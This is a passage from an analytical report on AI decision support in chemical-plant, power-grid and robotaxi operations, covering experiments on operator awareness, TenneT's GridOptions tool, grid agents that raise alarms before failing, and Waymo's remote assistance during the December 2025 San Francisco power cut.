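| | Fault A | Fault B | Fault C | Expected utility without C | Expected utility with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 62 | 25 |
| Action 2 | 40 | 90 | 10 | 55 | 28 |
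| Action 3 | 30 | 30 | 95 | 30 | 69 |

The last column assumes that a better diagram would have given C a probability of 0.6, A 0.28 and B 0.12. Action 3 would then score highest by a wide margin. In the diagram without C, that fault has a probability of zero, like the cracked cooler tube in the earlier tank example, so the 95 adds nothing to the sum. The program recommends action 1, which is worthless against C, and an operator couldn't detect the problem from its figure of 62.

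The search for contradictions might show that none of the listed faults explains the readings, but only if the new fault produces different readings. If C also produced a low nitrogen flow, the program might select a listed fault and find no contradiction.

The study tested neither possibility, because the researchers had built the AI's diagram for the three faults in the experiment. They thought modeling the whole plant would be too much work, and made a separate, smaller model for the reactor fault. The on-screen procedures also covered the plant's alarms. The faults may have been new to some of the students, but neither the software nor the procedures had to deal with an unexpected system state.

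### Faster work and lower awareness

| Measure | Group with the AI, compared with the group without |
|---|---|
| Time to first action | Shorter for both tank faults; no clear difference for the reactor fault |
| Accuracy of settings | Better on average, but it declined in the alarm flood |
| Final state of the plant | About the same |
| Overall workload | Slightly lower, possibly by chance |
| Frustration | Clearly lower |
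| Awareness as participants rated it afterwards (SART) | No clear difference |
| Awareness according to questions during the run (SPAM) | Clearly lower |

Abbas and colleagues write in their abstract and conclusion that the AI increased situation awareness, but in their introduction and discussion they write that awareness was, or might be, lower with the AI. They also warn that people may rely on it too much. The data better support the claim of lower awareness. The AI group had lower average scores on both measures of awareness, and the difference in SPAM was statistically significant. The group also had somewhat lower heart rates, which may mean that they felt less stress, but this doesn't show that they were more aware.

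A possible reason is that people with the AI looked more at the suggestion box than at the procedures during the first critical alarm, as eye tracking showed. Working through a full procedure takes longer, but it makes a person look at more of the plant and think about the cause.

Some of the lost awareness may be a side effect of success, which would be less worrying. Someone who fixes a fault quickly sees fewer alarms and opens fewer screens, and so has less to learn from during the run. Consistent with this, participants in both groups who had more alarms also tended to have higher SPAM scores. The lost awareness would still be a handicap if a second fault followed.

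Within the AI group, participants who kept closest to the recommended settings recovered faster and had higher SPAM scores. This casts some doubt on the idea that following the advice dulls awareness, although attentive people may simply be better at both. In a comparison of a few individuals, one participant who knew the industry fairly well used the ordinary procedures and largely ignored the AI. This participant was slower, had more alarms and failed, yet reported more trust in the AI than the participant who had followed it. The researchers suggest that the person realized afterwards that the advice would have worked, which is plausible but rests on a single participant.

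Awareness matters when the AI's advice is wrong, because operators then have only their own understanding to correct it with. The chemical-plant experiment suggests that this understanding may be weaker with an aid than without one. When the advice is right and the operator recovers the plant faster, weaker awareness may not matter much. A 2012 study by Hsieh and colleagues found that a diagnosis aid for nuclear operators cut both errors and decision time by 25% among 32 graduate students, but it didn't measure awareness.

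### When the alarms came all at once

The AI helped least with the reactor fault, the only one with an alarm flood. Abbas and colleagues found that participants followed the advice less accurately during this fault and felt a heavier workload. Part of the trouble was that the recommended setting had to rise and fall continually to hold the reactor's temperature steady, so participants had to keep adjusting it while also handling alarms. A recommended setting could be out of date by the time a participant had entered it. The researchers suggest that future agents should account for the time people take to respond.

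A wider version of the experiment shows how other kinds of support compare. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, describe its design, with 92 participants in four equal groups and a plant with 80 different alarms. The third and fourth groups had the same support as the two groups described above, and seem to be largely the same people. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, then used two statistical models to estimate each group's chance of success. For the reactor fault, the models disagree:

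| Group | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Paper procedures, alarms all in white | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Paper procedures, alarms colored by priority | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| On-screen procedures, colored alarms | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| On-screen procedures, colored alarms and AI | 0.31 | 0.45 |

The Bayesian network ranks the AI group third, while the regression ranks it first. The regression is probably the worse guide to the order because it has a single coefficient for group. It treats the four groups as steps on a scale and assumes that each step changes the odds in the same direction, so it can hardly show that colored alarms help and adding AI recommendations hurts. But the Bayesian network's ranking doesn't show that the AI did harm. When Amazu and colleagues compared the error rates directly, the difference between the last two groups was small enough to be due to chance.

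Coloring the alarms by priority was the only addition that significantly reduced errors in the alarm flood. This result is shaky, because the researchers made dozens of comparisons and a few will look significant by luck. The Toledo fire is another reason for caution, because an operator there took seven minutes to pass on the drum's high-level alarm even though it was color-coded as high priority.

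In both tank faults, the AI group reacted and recovered faster than the group with the same screens and no AI. Its plant also ended up in a better state after the loss of the main nitrogen supply. Nearly everyone in all four groups succeeded with the first fault, which left little room for improvement in the final result.

Abbas and colleagues conclude that AI may not be the best choice where awareness is crucial, but that it can help in emergencies when combined with training. The first claim follows from their results, but the second is harder to defend because the AI's advice had no clear benefit during the reactor fault, the closest thing to an emergency in the experiment.

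### Predicting which operators will fail

Abbas and colleagues also tried to predict when a participant was about to fail, using a *hidden Markov model*. Such a model assumes that the recorded data depend on an unobserved state, which changes over time with certain probabilities. The data were second-by-second records of the plant's readings, the alarms and the participant's actions on the screens. The model had three hidden states. When the researchers compared these with the outcomes, they found that one state appeared only in the runs of participants who failed, often well before the failure. They report an accuracy of 95.8%.

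This figure applies only to the reactor fault. The researchers don't mention setting aside some participants to test the model on, and if they scored it on the same runs used to build it, its accuracy would probably be lower for new people. Also, by the estimates in the table above, between 55% and 69% of the participants with on-screen procedures failed, so a program that always predicted failure would be right more than half the time.

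Amazu and colleagues tested their models on held-out data over 1,000 random splits. Their Bayesian network was right 89.5% of the time across all three faults, compared with about 72% for always predicting success, and it identified 78% of the failures. However, its best predictor was the total number of alarms in the run, which is known only when the run ends. The result therefore shows which runs tend to go badly, but the model can't yet be used to warn operators during a run.

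The time to a participant's first action did not predict failure. Reacting faster was one of the clearest benefits of the AI, but it did not seem to determine whether a participant succeeded.

Abbas and colleagues would like to use such predictions to trigger a handover. If the model predicted that the operator would fail, the software would offer to take over, and the operator would have to approve. In an alarm flood, this request would be one more message for the operator to deal with. A more serious problem is that the researchers call the gap between a participant's setting and the recommended one an "error". This is fair in an experiment where the advice is right, but in an unexpected state, an operator might depart from the advice because she has understood something that the software doesn't account for. A model trained on these runs could mistakenly classify her as failing, and the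 software would then offer to take over even though its advice was wrong.

### Out of the loop

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. Operators then get less practice running the plant, but they must still take over when something difficult happens, with faded skills and little knowledge of what the plant has been doing recently. Researchers call this being *out of the loop*.

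In 2014, Linda Onnasch and three colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments on automation. More automation generally improved performance and reduced workload as long as it worked. When it failed, people with more automation performed worse and tended to have less situation awareness. The harm was most likely when the automation moved from analyzing information to choosing actions.

The suggestion box in the formaldehyde plant was on the risky side of that line because it told participants what to do. On the tank faults, participants with the AI worked faster and felt less frustrated but had lower awareness on one of the two measures, which resembles the first half of the meta-analysis's findings. The experiment couldn't test the second half because the AI never failed. If the usual pattern holds, participants with the AI would have done worse than the others once it gave bad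 advice.

A common remedy is to automate only part of the task so that people stay involved. Amazu and colleagues cite work by Endsley and David Kaber in support of such intermediate levels of automation. The participants with the AI worked at an intermediate level, since they made every adjustment by hand, but their SPAM scores were still lower. Carrying out steps they didn't choose may add little to people's understanding of the situation.

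The experiment couldn't measure whether operators' skills fade when they rely on AI recommendations, because the longest run took 18 minutes and the students had few skills to lose. Operators who had followed good advice for five years might do much worse without it, or their experience might help them notice sooner when it was wrong. Abbas and colleagues agree that they need to study larger groups and real operators.

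### Falling back to manual control

After the reactor fault, Abbas and colleagues saw two options for situations in which people can't keep up with the advice. The software could take full control, or the operator could set the advice aside and work by hand. Full control would solve the delay if the diagnosis is right, but if it is wrong, no operator would be there to check the diagram's output before the software adjusts the valves.

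Manual control is a safe fallback only if the operator has time for it. By the evening, operators at Toledo had switched many of the automatic controls to manual. One of them told the CSB that "almost everything's in manual and alarms are still just pouring in." Each control they took over was another thing to watch. Practice would have helped, but the operators had no simulator for the unit at the center of the trouble, and many had qualified to run it with little or no experience of serious upsets.

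A fallback also requires someone to know that the software's model no longer fits the plant. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in December 2025 by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in six other countries, gives guidance on adding AI to the computer systems that run physical equipment. Two of the risks it includes apply here, models that drift over time and bypasses of safety processes. The formaldehyde AI would be exposed to drift. Its diagram contained the plant's equations and its agents learned on a simulator, so both would become less accurate as equipment aged or engineers changed it. The check on the agent's settings might not reveal this, because its range would be out of date too.

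People's models of a plant go out of date in the same way. During maintenance in 2022, the Toledo refinery changed how a gauge measured the water in a vessel. Before the change, water started to spill into the naphtha line when the gauge read 100%. Afterwards it started to spill at 69%, and the operators did not know. An AI component trained on the old readings would have made the same mistake, and so would an operator who switched it off and relied on her own experience.

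When neither the software nor the operator can be trusted to understand what the plant is doing, it may be better to make the plant easier to control. The CSB concluded that the Toledo operators could probably have coped with the alarms if they had shut down the crude oil unit or let its contents circulate without processing new oil. They could have taken either step without knowing where the naphtha was coming from, and it would have given them time to find the valve that one of them had opened at 17:41.

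## AI advice in the Dutch grid control room

TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, has given AI advice to operators in a working control room, whereas the students in the formaldehyde experiment worked on a simulated plant. TenneT's GridOptions tool recommends ways to relieve overloaded lines, but the operators make every decision and arrange the switching. In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) call it one of the first AI-based tools of its kind in a transmission operator's control room.

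### Congestion and the N-1 rule

Operators call a grid *congested* when power flows exceed the limits of its lines, or would exceed them after a failure that operators must plan for. The usual standard is the *N-1 rule*, which requires that if any one of the grid's N elements fails, the others stay within their limits.

Suppose three equal lines, each rated at 100 megawatts, supply a city with 180 megawatts, so each carries 60. If one fails, the other two carry 90 each, which is safe. If a second fails, the last line has to carry all 180 and will soon trip too. If each line carried 70 megawatts, the grid would already be congested, even though no line was near its limit, because losing one would put 105 megawatts on each of the others.

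A plan computed for the first loss doesn't cover the second. Once a line has failed, the N-1 rule applies to the two remaining lines, so they may carry only 100 megawatts between them. The operators have to reroute or cut 80 megawatts before anything else fails. They could prepare for every pair of failures in advance, but this would take far more calculation, because a grid with 1,000 elements has 1,000 possible single failures and 499,500 possible pairs.

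One remedy is *redispatch*, in which the grid operator pays some power plants to produce more and others less. A cheaper one is to change the grid's *topology*, the way its lines connect. In a substation, lines attach to conductors called busbars, and a switch called a coupler joins them. Opening the coupler splits the substation electrically, so power takes different routes through the grid. This costs very little, but the grid has a great many possible topologies. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) reports that grid engineers still look for solutions by hand, using experience and checking each idea in a simulation.

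### How GridOptions searches

*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version of the tool, which covered a part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid with nine controllable substations, where new solar parks were changing the power flows. TenneT supplied forecasts of generation and demand for the next day, and the tool used them to calculate how heavily each line would be loaded. The accuracy of its congestion forecast therefore depended on the accuracy of TenneT's forecasts.

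To find remedies, the program used the *DC approximation*, a fast calculation that leaves out voltage and reactive power, to estimate the line loads for every allowed topology at each time step, both with everything in service and after each single failure. It then discarded topologies that caused overloads and favored those that would stay safe for many hours. From the rest it built *strategies*, each a sequence of topologies for the whole day, and gave each strategy a penalty score based on line loads, the amount of switching and the number of open couplers.

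There is no single correct way to weigh these factors, so the program repeated the search with many random weights. In an invented example, strategy A has a peak load of 85% and needs six switching actions, while strategy B has a peak load of 98% and needs one. If each switching action counts as much as one percentage point of load, A scores 91 and B scores 99, so A is better because lower scores are preferred. If each action counts as much as five points, A scores 115 and B scores 103, so B is better.

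The program then grouped the strategies by the substations they used and took a few from each group, which left 20 to 30. Without this variety, an unforeseen fault such as a jammed switch at one substation could leave the operators with no options. TenneT's usual simulator then recalculated the selected strategies without the DC approximation. Viebahn and colleagues found that fairly simple strategies often reduced the load on congested lines by 10 to 20%.

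GridOptions is an AI component because it searches for actions, although it doesn't learn. But in its first deployment, the search ran offline on data from past days. Operators received a fixed shortlist of strategies, which the tool tested each day against the new forecast. TenneT could revise the list about once a month, after going through new strategies with the operators. The shortlist was a sensible compromise for ordinary congestion, because the full search was slow and operators have to understand an unfamiliar strategy thoroughly before they can use it. However, the shortlist is most likely to lack a good strategy on a day unlike any of those used in the search.

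A faster search could ease the first of these problems. Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, treat consecutive hours with the same topology as one block. Choosing freely among 100 topologies every hour would give 10⁴⁸ possible 24-hour plans. If a plan may change topology at most twice, there are only 277 ways to divide the day into blocks, and the program can search for the best topology for each block separately. On one highly congested day, the method found all the best trade-offs in under three minutes, not counting the load calculations beforehand.

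It also found plans with little switching and no overloads that an evolutionary search had missed. Groeneveld and colleagues didn't compare their method with GridOptions, so nobody knows whether GridOptions misses such plans too. An operator couldn't tell from the list, because the variety of the options doesn't show whether a simpler one is missing.

Both methods treat the forecast as fixed. Voltages may still be unsafe when Groeneveld's method finds no overloads, and rising voltage caused the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. GridOptions' final calculation is more complete, but the search in its first version did not consider voltage when choosing strategies.

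### Evidence for and against each option

GridOptions shows the strategies in a table, one per row, next to the default of leaving all couplers closed. For each hour, the operator sees the highest line load with everything in service, the highest load after the worst single failure, the number of substations to change and the number of open couplers. Yellow and red mark loads above the warning thresholds. In one example, the default would have left the grid congested for many hours, while an alternative removed the overloads in all but one time step.

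The developers call this *evaluative AI*, an idea from a 2023 paper by Tim Miller. An operator given a single recommendation can only accept or reject it. If she sees the evidence for and against several options, she can add what she knows, such as that a crew is about to start work at one of the substations. Leyli-abadi and colleagues expect this to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance on the software. That is plausible, but the evidence for every option comes from the same forecast and grid model, so comparing the options won't reveal an error in either.

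Information also flows only from the tool to the operator. In the first version, the dashboard displayed finished results and wasn't connected to the program that calculated them. Viebahn and colleagues recorded operators using the tool and found that the only choice that affected the data was which day and version to load. Every other click opened a different view of the same results. An operator who hears by phone that a coupler is stuck can rule out the strategies that need it, but she can't enter this fact and ask for new strategies.

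### Eight operators try the tool

The recordings were part of a trial funded by AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control. All eight senior operators who used GridOptions took part. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. Four operators needed no help, two asked a question only about the last tasks, and two needed help more often, but nobody failed.

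| Measure, from 0 to 100 | Score | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the tasks | 90 | 8 |
| Trust in AI decision support | 69 | 8 |
| Usability | 92 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |

The last two scores come from a second round with freer tasks. The researchers chose two of the three operators for it because they had done very well in the first round. A workload of zero suggests that the tasks were easy for them, so it is weak evidence about workload when several lines have failed. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test stressful situations, or whether operators would notice a poor solution from the tool.

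The operators sometimes skipped the drawing of the exact switching actions because they already knew them. Skipping it saves time when the strategy is familiar, but could cause mistakes if the tool began to offer new strategies every day.

AI4REALNET has planned broader tests. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NetWork operation*, the project's official report for the year to September 2025, lists 62 performance indicators, 12 scenarios, and programs that simulate cyberattacks and equipment failures. It describes how to measure operators' workload and trust but gives no results from operators.

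### Three patterns of cooperation

One-way advice is least useful when the forecast is wrong. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a thesis written at TenneT, describes how operators then have to search many separate systems for a remedy. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) proposes that operators and software plan together, in a different way for each timeframe.

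| | Real time | Intraday | Day-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Low | Medium | High |
| Operator's part | Narrows the problem and chooses a plan | Weighs cost against risk and refines the plans | Compares forecasts and looks for patterns |
| AI's part | Searches fast within the operator's limits | Searches again each time the operator adds a condition | Searches under several forecasts |
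| Result | One plan | A set of plans to apply in stages | Groups of plans for different weather |

A day ahead, the software might show four forecasts that put the congestion in different places. The operator picks two that differ and requests strategies for each. She then has the software test the strategies for one forecast against the other, to find a plan that works under both. Since there is still time, she can wait before carrying it out.

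During the day, the operator might notice that most of the good strategies share one substation setting. She locks in that setting and asks the software for the best second step, then repeats the process for a third. After she adopts the plans, the software keeps checking them against new forecasts and alerts her when they stop working. An alert could be an early sign that the grid has entered a state nobody planned for.

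Koster and colleagues designed these patterns based on two sessions in TenneT's control room, in which senior and regional operators explained their reasoning aloud. The paper sketches an interface but does not report a trial of it, so there is no evidence yet that operators would work this way or that doing so would improve their decisions.

### An unplanned outage, step by step

The real-time pattern begins when a line fails without warning. The researchers divide the work of both the software and the operator into perceiving, deciding and acting.

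| Step | Who | Type | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI | Perceives | Detects the outage and a severe violation of the safety limits |
| 2 | AI | Suggests | Sends an alert that shows how urgent the problem is |
| 3 | Operator | Perceives | Reads the alert and identifies the problem |
| 4 | Operator | Decides | Concludes that she must act at once |
| 5 | Operator | Perceives | Looks at the existing plans, which assume a single failure |
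| 6 | Operator | Decides | Chooses to check them quickly against a second failure, using the latest data |
| 7 | Operator | Acts | Limits the search to one region and to less than five minutes |
| 8 | AI | Acts | Searches for plans that would withstand the second failure |
| 9 | AI | Presents | Shows the results and their trade-offs |
| 10 | Operator | Perceives | Compares the options |
| 11 | Operator | Decides | Chooses a plan, which she then has to put into practice |

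In the three-line example, the first failure leaves 90 megawatts on each of the other two lines, and the existing plan correctly shows this as safe. The check in step 6 shows that a second failure would put 180 megawatts on the last line. In step 8, the software looks for a way to move 80 megawatts elsewhere.

The search has to fit into the time available. Mussi and colleagues define the *last time to decide* as the deadline minus the time the chosen action takes. If a line will trip in 20 minutes and the switching takes 12, the operator has eight minutes to decide, and a five-minute search would use most of them.

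The pattern also relies on the operator knowing what has failed. Koster and colleagues observe that uncertainty falls and time pressure rises as real-time operation approaches. This holds for weather forecasts and for outages that the software has identified correctly. In an unexpected state, uncertainty and time pressure can both be high, as they were at FirstEnergy in 2003. An operator might then restrict the search to the wrong region and quickly get a convincing plan that doesn't address the actual failure.

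The day-ahead pattern handles uncertainty better because the operator compares possible futures before choosing a plan. A shorter version might work in an emergency. The software could run the search for two possible sets of failed lines, and the operator could choose a plan that is safe in both cases while someone checks which lines have actually failed.

### Agents that warn before they fail

With TenneT's tool, the operator stays in charge throughout. Alternatively, an AI agent can run the grid and warn a person when it predicts that it will fail. RTE, the French transmission operator, and its partners tested this approach in a 2021 competition for software agents. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules and results.

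Each agent controlled a simulated grid for 24 separate weeks, in five-minute steps. It could switch lines, reconfigure substations or change the output of power plants. About once a day, an "opponent" program disconnected one of ten lines for two to eight hours. Lines that stayed overloaded for too long disconnected automatically, and a week ended early if any customers lost power.

An agent could send an alarm naming which of three regions it expected trouble in. Each alarm used one point from a budget that represented the operator's limited attention. The budget held at most three points and refilled at 1.5 points a day, so an agent with a full budget could send three alarms in a row but then had to wait 16 hours for the next.

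An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the blackout. A later one would leave the operator no time to study the problem, and an earlier one would be too vague. According to the paper, an alarm sent t minutes ahead earned

S = 100 × (1 − |35 − t| / 25) × F,

where F was 1 for the right region and 0.67 for the wrong one. A perfect alarm thus came 35 minutes ahead. An agent that avoided a blackout scored 100 for that week, and one that caused a blackout without a valid alarm scored −200. The alarm score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest.

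| | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks completed without a blackout | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Blackouts with a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Share of time with too little budget for an alarm | 1.5% | 10% |

The agents were poor at naming the region. The published scores fit the formula only if the fraction is squared, which makes it more lenient about timing. Working backward from the scores with the squared version implies that only one of the nine valid alarms named the right region. An operator who trusted the other eight would have started looking in the wrong region.

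Many of the failed alarms came too late. The winner's three failed alarms all came ten minutes before the blackout, often right after the opponent had disconnected an important high-voltage line. The runner-up once warned 75 minutes ahead, then used up its budget and could not warn again. Marot and colleagues conclude that neither agent was trustworthy enough yet.

They also tested simple alarm rules on two of their own agents. The passive agent did nothing to prevent overloads, while the active agent used simulations to choose remedies. The first rule sent an alarm when one line was out and another was overloaded. The second rule also simulated the loss of each line that the opponent might attack. Over 24 month-long runs, all of which ended in blackouts, the second rule raised successful alarms from 14 to 21 for the passive agent, but only from 10 to 13 for the active one. The passive agent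 failed in simple ways that a rule could detect. The active agent solved the easy problems, so its failures were harder to predict. A more capable agent may therefore need a better warning system, even if it fails less often.

No operator received any of these alarms. The budget and the ideal 35-minute lead were the organizers' assumptions about human attention, and a real crew might need more time to take over a grid that an agent had been reconfiguring for days.

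### When an agent's confidence misleads

The winning agent sent an alarm only when it could find no series of actions to relieve an overload. A neural network predicted what each action would do, and the simulator checked the most promising ones. This worked because the agent had access to the complete state of the simulated grid. In a control room, the simulator depends on a model that can be wrong. If the model showed a failed line as still in service, as MISO's did in 2003, the network and the simulator could both wrongly predict that a plan would work, and the agent would send no alarm.

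The training environment also covered fewer situations than a real grid. The opponent never attacked two lines at once, so an agent trained there would have no experience of simultaneous attacks. It might still cope with them, but its confidence would be extrapolated from milder events.

An agent's confidence can look accurate on average but be badly wrong when the operator most needs a warning. Suppose an agent always reports 95% confidence. It is right 95% of the time in ordinary hours, but only 30% of the time in the one hour in a thousand that is unlike its training. Over all hours it is right 94.9% of the time, so the average barely shows the error.

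AI4REALNET's researchers are working on better measures of uncertainty. According to CORDIS, these include *conformal prediction*, which uses past errors to put a range around each new prediction. If 95% of past errors in a line's predicted load were below 8 megawatts, the range would be 8 megawatts either way. The range is reliable only while new cases resemble past ones. The project is also studying *evidential networks*, which estimate how well the training data support a prediction. That is closer to what an operator needs, although the estimate is also learned and can also fail when new cases differ from past ones.

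Slides from AI4REALNET (2026) show an alarm function in AINETUS, the project's AI assistant for power grids. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that AINETUS will also include modules for measuring uncertainty. Because the software is open source, other groups could test an agent by leaving one kind of failure out of its training and counting how often it warns operators when that failure occurs.

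### What operators expect from new tools

For *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools in power grid operations*, Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026) surveyed 15 grid operators in the Nordic countries. The operators regarded automation as essential because a more volatile grid requires more active balancing, but they worried about its reliability, about stress and about the skills they would need. Some were hesitant because of their experience with outdated systems and too many tools. The sample is too small to establish how common these views are, but the complaint about too many tools matches what Koster found at TenneT.

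### Language-model assistants

Several organizations hope that language models can reduce the number of screens an operator has to search. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) proposes a language model that works with a simulated copy of the grid, because operators under time pressure must now choose the data, run the simulations and interpret the results themselves. *eGridGPT*, from a US national laboratory, describes an assistant that analyzes procedures, suggests actions and tests them in a simulation. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, June 2026) presents a related alarm dashboard that runs on the laboratory's own computers. Germany's Fraunhofer institute showed its GridCompanion in April. According to VDE (2026), it also runs locally and helps staff with analysis but does not intervene in the grid.

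The California grid operator has gone further and uses language-model agents. Khuhro (2026), in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, reports that each night the agents check more than 500 requests to take generators and other equipment out of service, in under eight minutes. The agents compare the requests with past ones and flag anomalies, and staff see the evidence and make the final decision. Khuhro works for the company that built the system, and he doesn't report how many problems it missed. The job is also mostly planning, where a reviewer has hours to correct an error. It is a sensible place to start, and it fits the advice in EPRI Journal, published by the US power industry's research institute, to begin with decisions that have minor consequences.

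Behr (2025) reported in *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge* that leading language models did poorly when the same institute tested them on power-system questions in 2025. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so those scores are a poor guide to how current assistants would perform. Out-of-date information about the grid is a more lasting problem, because even a better model can't work out a switch position that nobody has sent it.

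At the panel that Khuhro describes, Alex Anderson of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory warned that stale data can lead to invalid answers and possibly to cascading failures. In his team's design, language-model agents call conventional power-flow programs and repeat the contingency analysis for any action they recommend. This should catch many errors in the model's reasoning. But if the original calculation and the check both use the same outdated record of a breaker's position, the check won't catch the error. A call from the substation could correct it if the operator can enter the reported position and have the assistant recalculate.

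## Robotaxis and their remote assistants in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025

Waymo's robotaxis reverse the roles in the Dutch control room, where software advises and people act. Waymo's software drives the car and sends a request to a person in a distant office when it cannot determine how to proceed. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and so many cars sent requests at once that Waymo's staff could not keep up. Some cars stood at intersections waiting for answers.

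### How remote assistance works

*Remote assistance* is information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless vehicle. This definition comes from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board. Remote assistance differs from remote driving, in which a person steers the car over a data link. Waymo explained its own arrangement to Senator Edward Markey in a letter of February 2026, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published. The company wrote that its assistants never drive the cars. (The nearest thing to an exception is a tool that can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour. Nobody had used it outside training.)

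Waymo's AI driving software uses learned models to interpret sensor data, and it does all the steering and braking. When a situation is ambiguous, the software sends a request to a pool of remote assistants, and one with the right certification replies. The request may be to check whether the car is clean or to advise on how to get around an obstacle. The software can use or reject the advice. According to Waymo, a reply takes seconds on average. Nobody watches any one car continuously, and after replying, the assistant returns to the pool to take a request from another car.

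Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time, around half in the United States and half in the Philippines. That is roughly one assistant for every 43 cars in its fleet of more than 3,000. The company plans its staffing from records of past requests, by city and time of day, and from the number of trips it expects. This is efficient on an ordinary day, because few cars need help at once.

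Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes it also requests confirmation that it is safe to go. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's first account of the outage, says Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment.

Waymo told Markey that its software resolves the vast majority of its requests to remote assistants before anyone replies. A slow reply does no harm in those cases. But a car that had requested confirmation at an unlit traffic light waited for the reply, so a delay left it standing in traffic.

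### The afternoon of 20 December

The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi companies to carry passengers, asked what had happened. Waymo (2026) answered on 30 January. Two weeks later, the city's transport agency replied in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) on behalf of the police, the fire department and the emergency managers.

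| Time | Waymo's account | The city's records |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic lights are dark. For some hours the cars cross them without notable trouble | |
| 14:20 | | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts to call cars back because its own facilities have lost power | Dispatchers start to call Waymo's hotline for emergency services |
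| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual number, and replies slow down | |
| 17:14 | | An ambulance sets out. A stalled Waymo car stops it on the way, and it arrives 40 minutes late |
| 17:43 | | A dispatcher calls the hotline about a car blocking a street near a fire, and is still on hold at 17:53 |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the parking and recall of cars | |
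| 18:00–20:00 | | The city receives more reports than at any other time that day |

Between noon and 23:00, 829 Waymo cars spent some time driving in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that companies must report to the commission, in which a car cannot proceed for two minutes or more without outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself afterward. In the rest, Waymo's staff or others had to retrieve the car by hand.

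The city identified 42 separate incidents with driverless cars between 14:00 and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a stalled Waymo car blocked a bus or other transit vehicle, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. A quarter of the reports mentioned more than one driverless car.

Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, totaling two hours and 36 minutes. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The dispatchers were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly.

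### What the two accounts leave open

The 96% figure fits the city's evidence. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, counted at least 63 manual retrievals, just under 4% of 1,593. But the percentage reflects only how the stops ended, so it would include both a car that waited two minutes and one that blocked a street for 50 minutes before driving off.

Waymo argues, fairly, that the total number of long stops exaggerates the trouble its cars had at dark signals, because some stopped for ordinary reasons such as congestion or another driver's erratic behavior. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so even if every long stop had happened at one, roughly three-quarters of the crossings would have involved no long stop. Waymo did not give the number of long stops on a normal Saturday, which would show how many the outage added.

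Waymo knew of two cars that police or firefighters had moved by hand, while the city had records of at least four. The city thinks its numbers are too low because its staff put responding to the emergency ahead of keeping records. It also concedes that it can't fully separate the harm done by the stalled cars from that done by the power cut.

The peak in reports after 17:55 is harder to interpret. Suspending the service stopped new rides, but the cars still had to reach a depot or parking place, often through the same dark intersections, which could explain the peak. Other possible explanations are a delay between incidents and the phone calls about them, and the growing traffic jams, in which a stalled car affects more people.

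Settling these questions would require the start time, length, place and cause of each stop, and minute-by-minute counts of requests and available assistants. The commission receives detailed reports on stops, but the city can't see them because Waymo claims they are confidential. At a hearing before the city's supervisors on 2 March 2026, Waymo apologized for the disruption but declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many cars it had per assistant.

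*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that all seven companies the office questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff help the cars. Waymo told the senator that the raw number of requests was not material to understanding how well its software drives. That may be true of the software alone, but if cars and assistants form one joint system, the number of requests determines whether there are enough assistants to answer them.

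### How a queue gets out of hand

The real numbers are secret, so these are invented. Suppose each car in a fleet of 3,000 sends a request every 30 minutes on average. The assistants receive 100 requests a minute and can clear 120. A power cut then hits an area with 750 of the cars, and each starts sending a request every ten minutes. Together they now send 75 requests a minute instead of 25, which raises the fleet's total to 150.

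If λ requests arrive each minute and the staff clear μ, then the backlog after t minutes is

B = (λ − μ) × t,

and the newest request has to wait

W = B / μ.

After 20 minutes, 30 × 20 = 600 requests are waiting, and the newest will wait 600 / 120 = 5 minutes.

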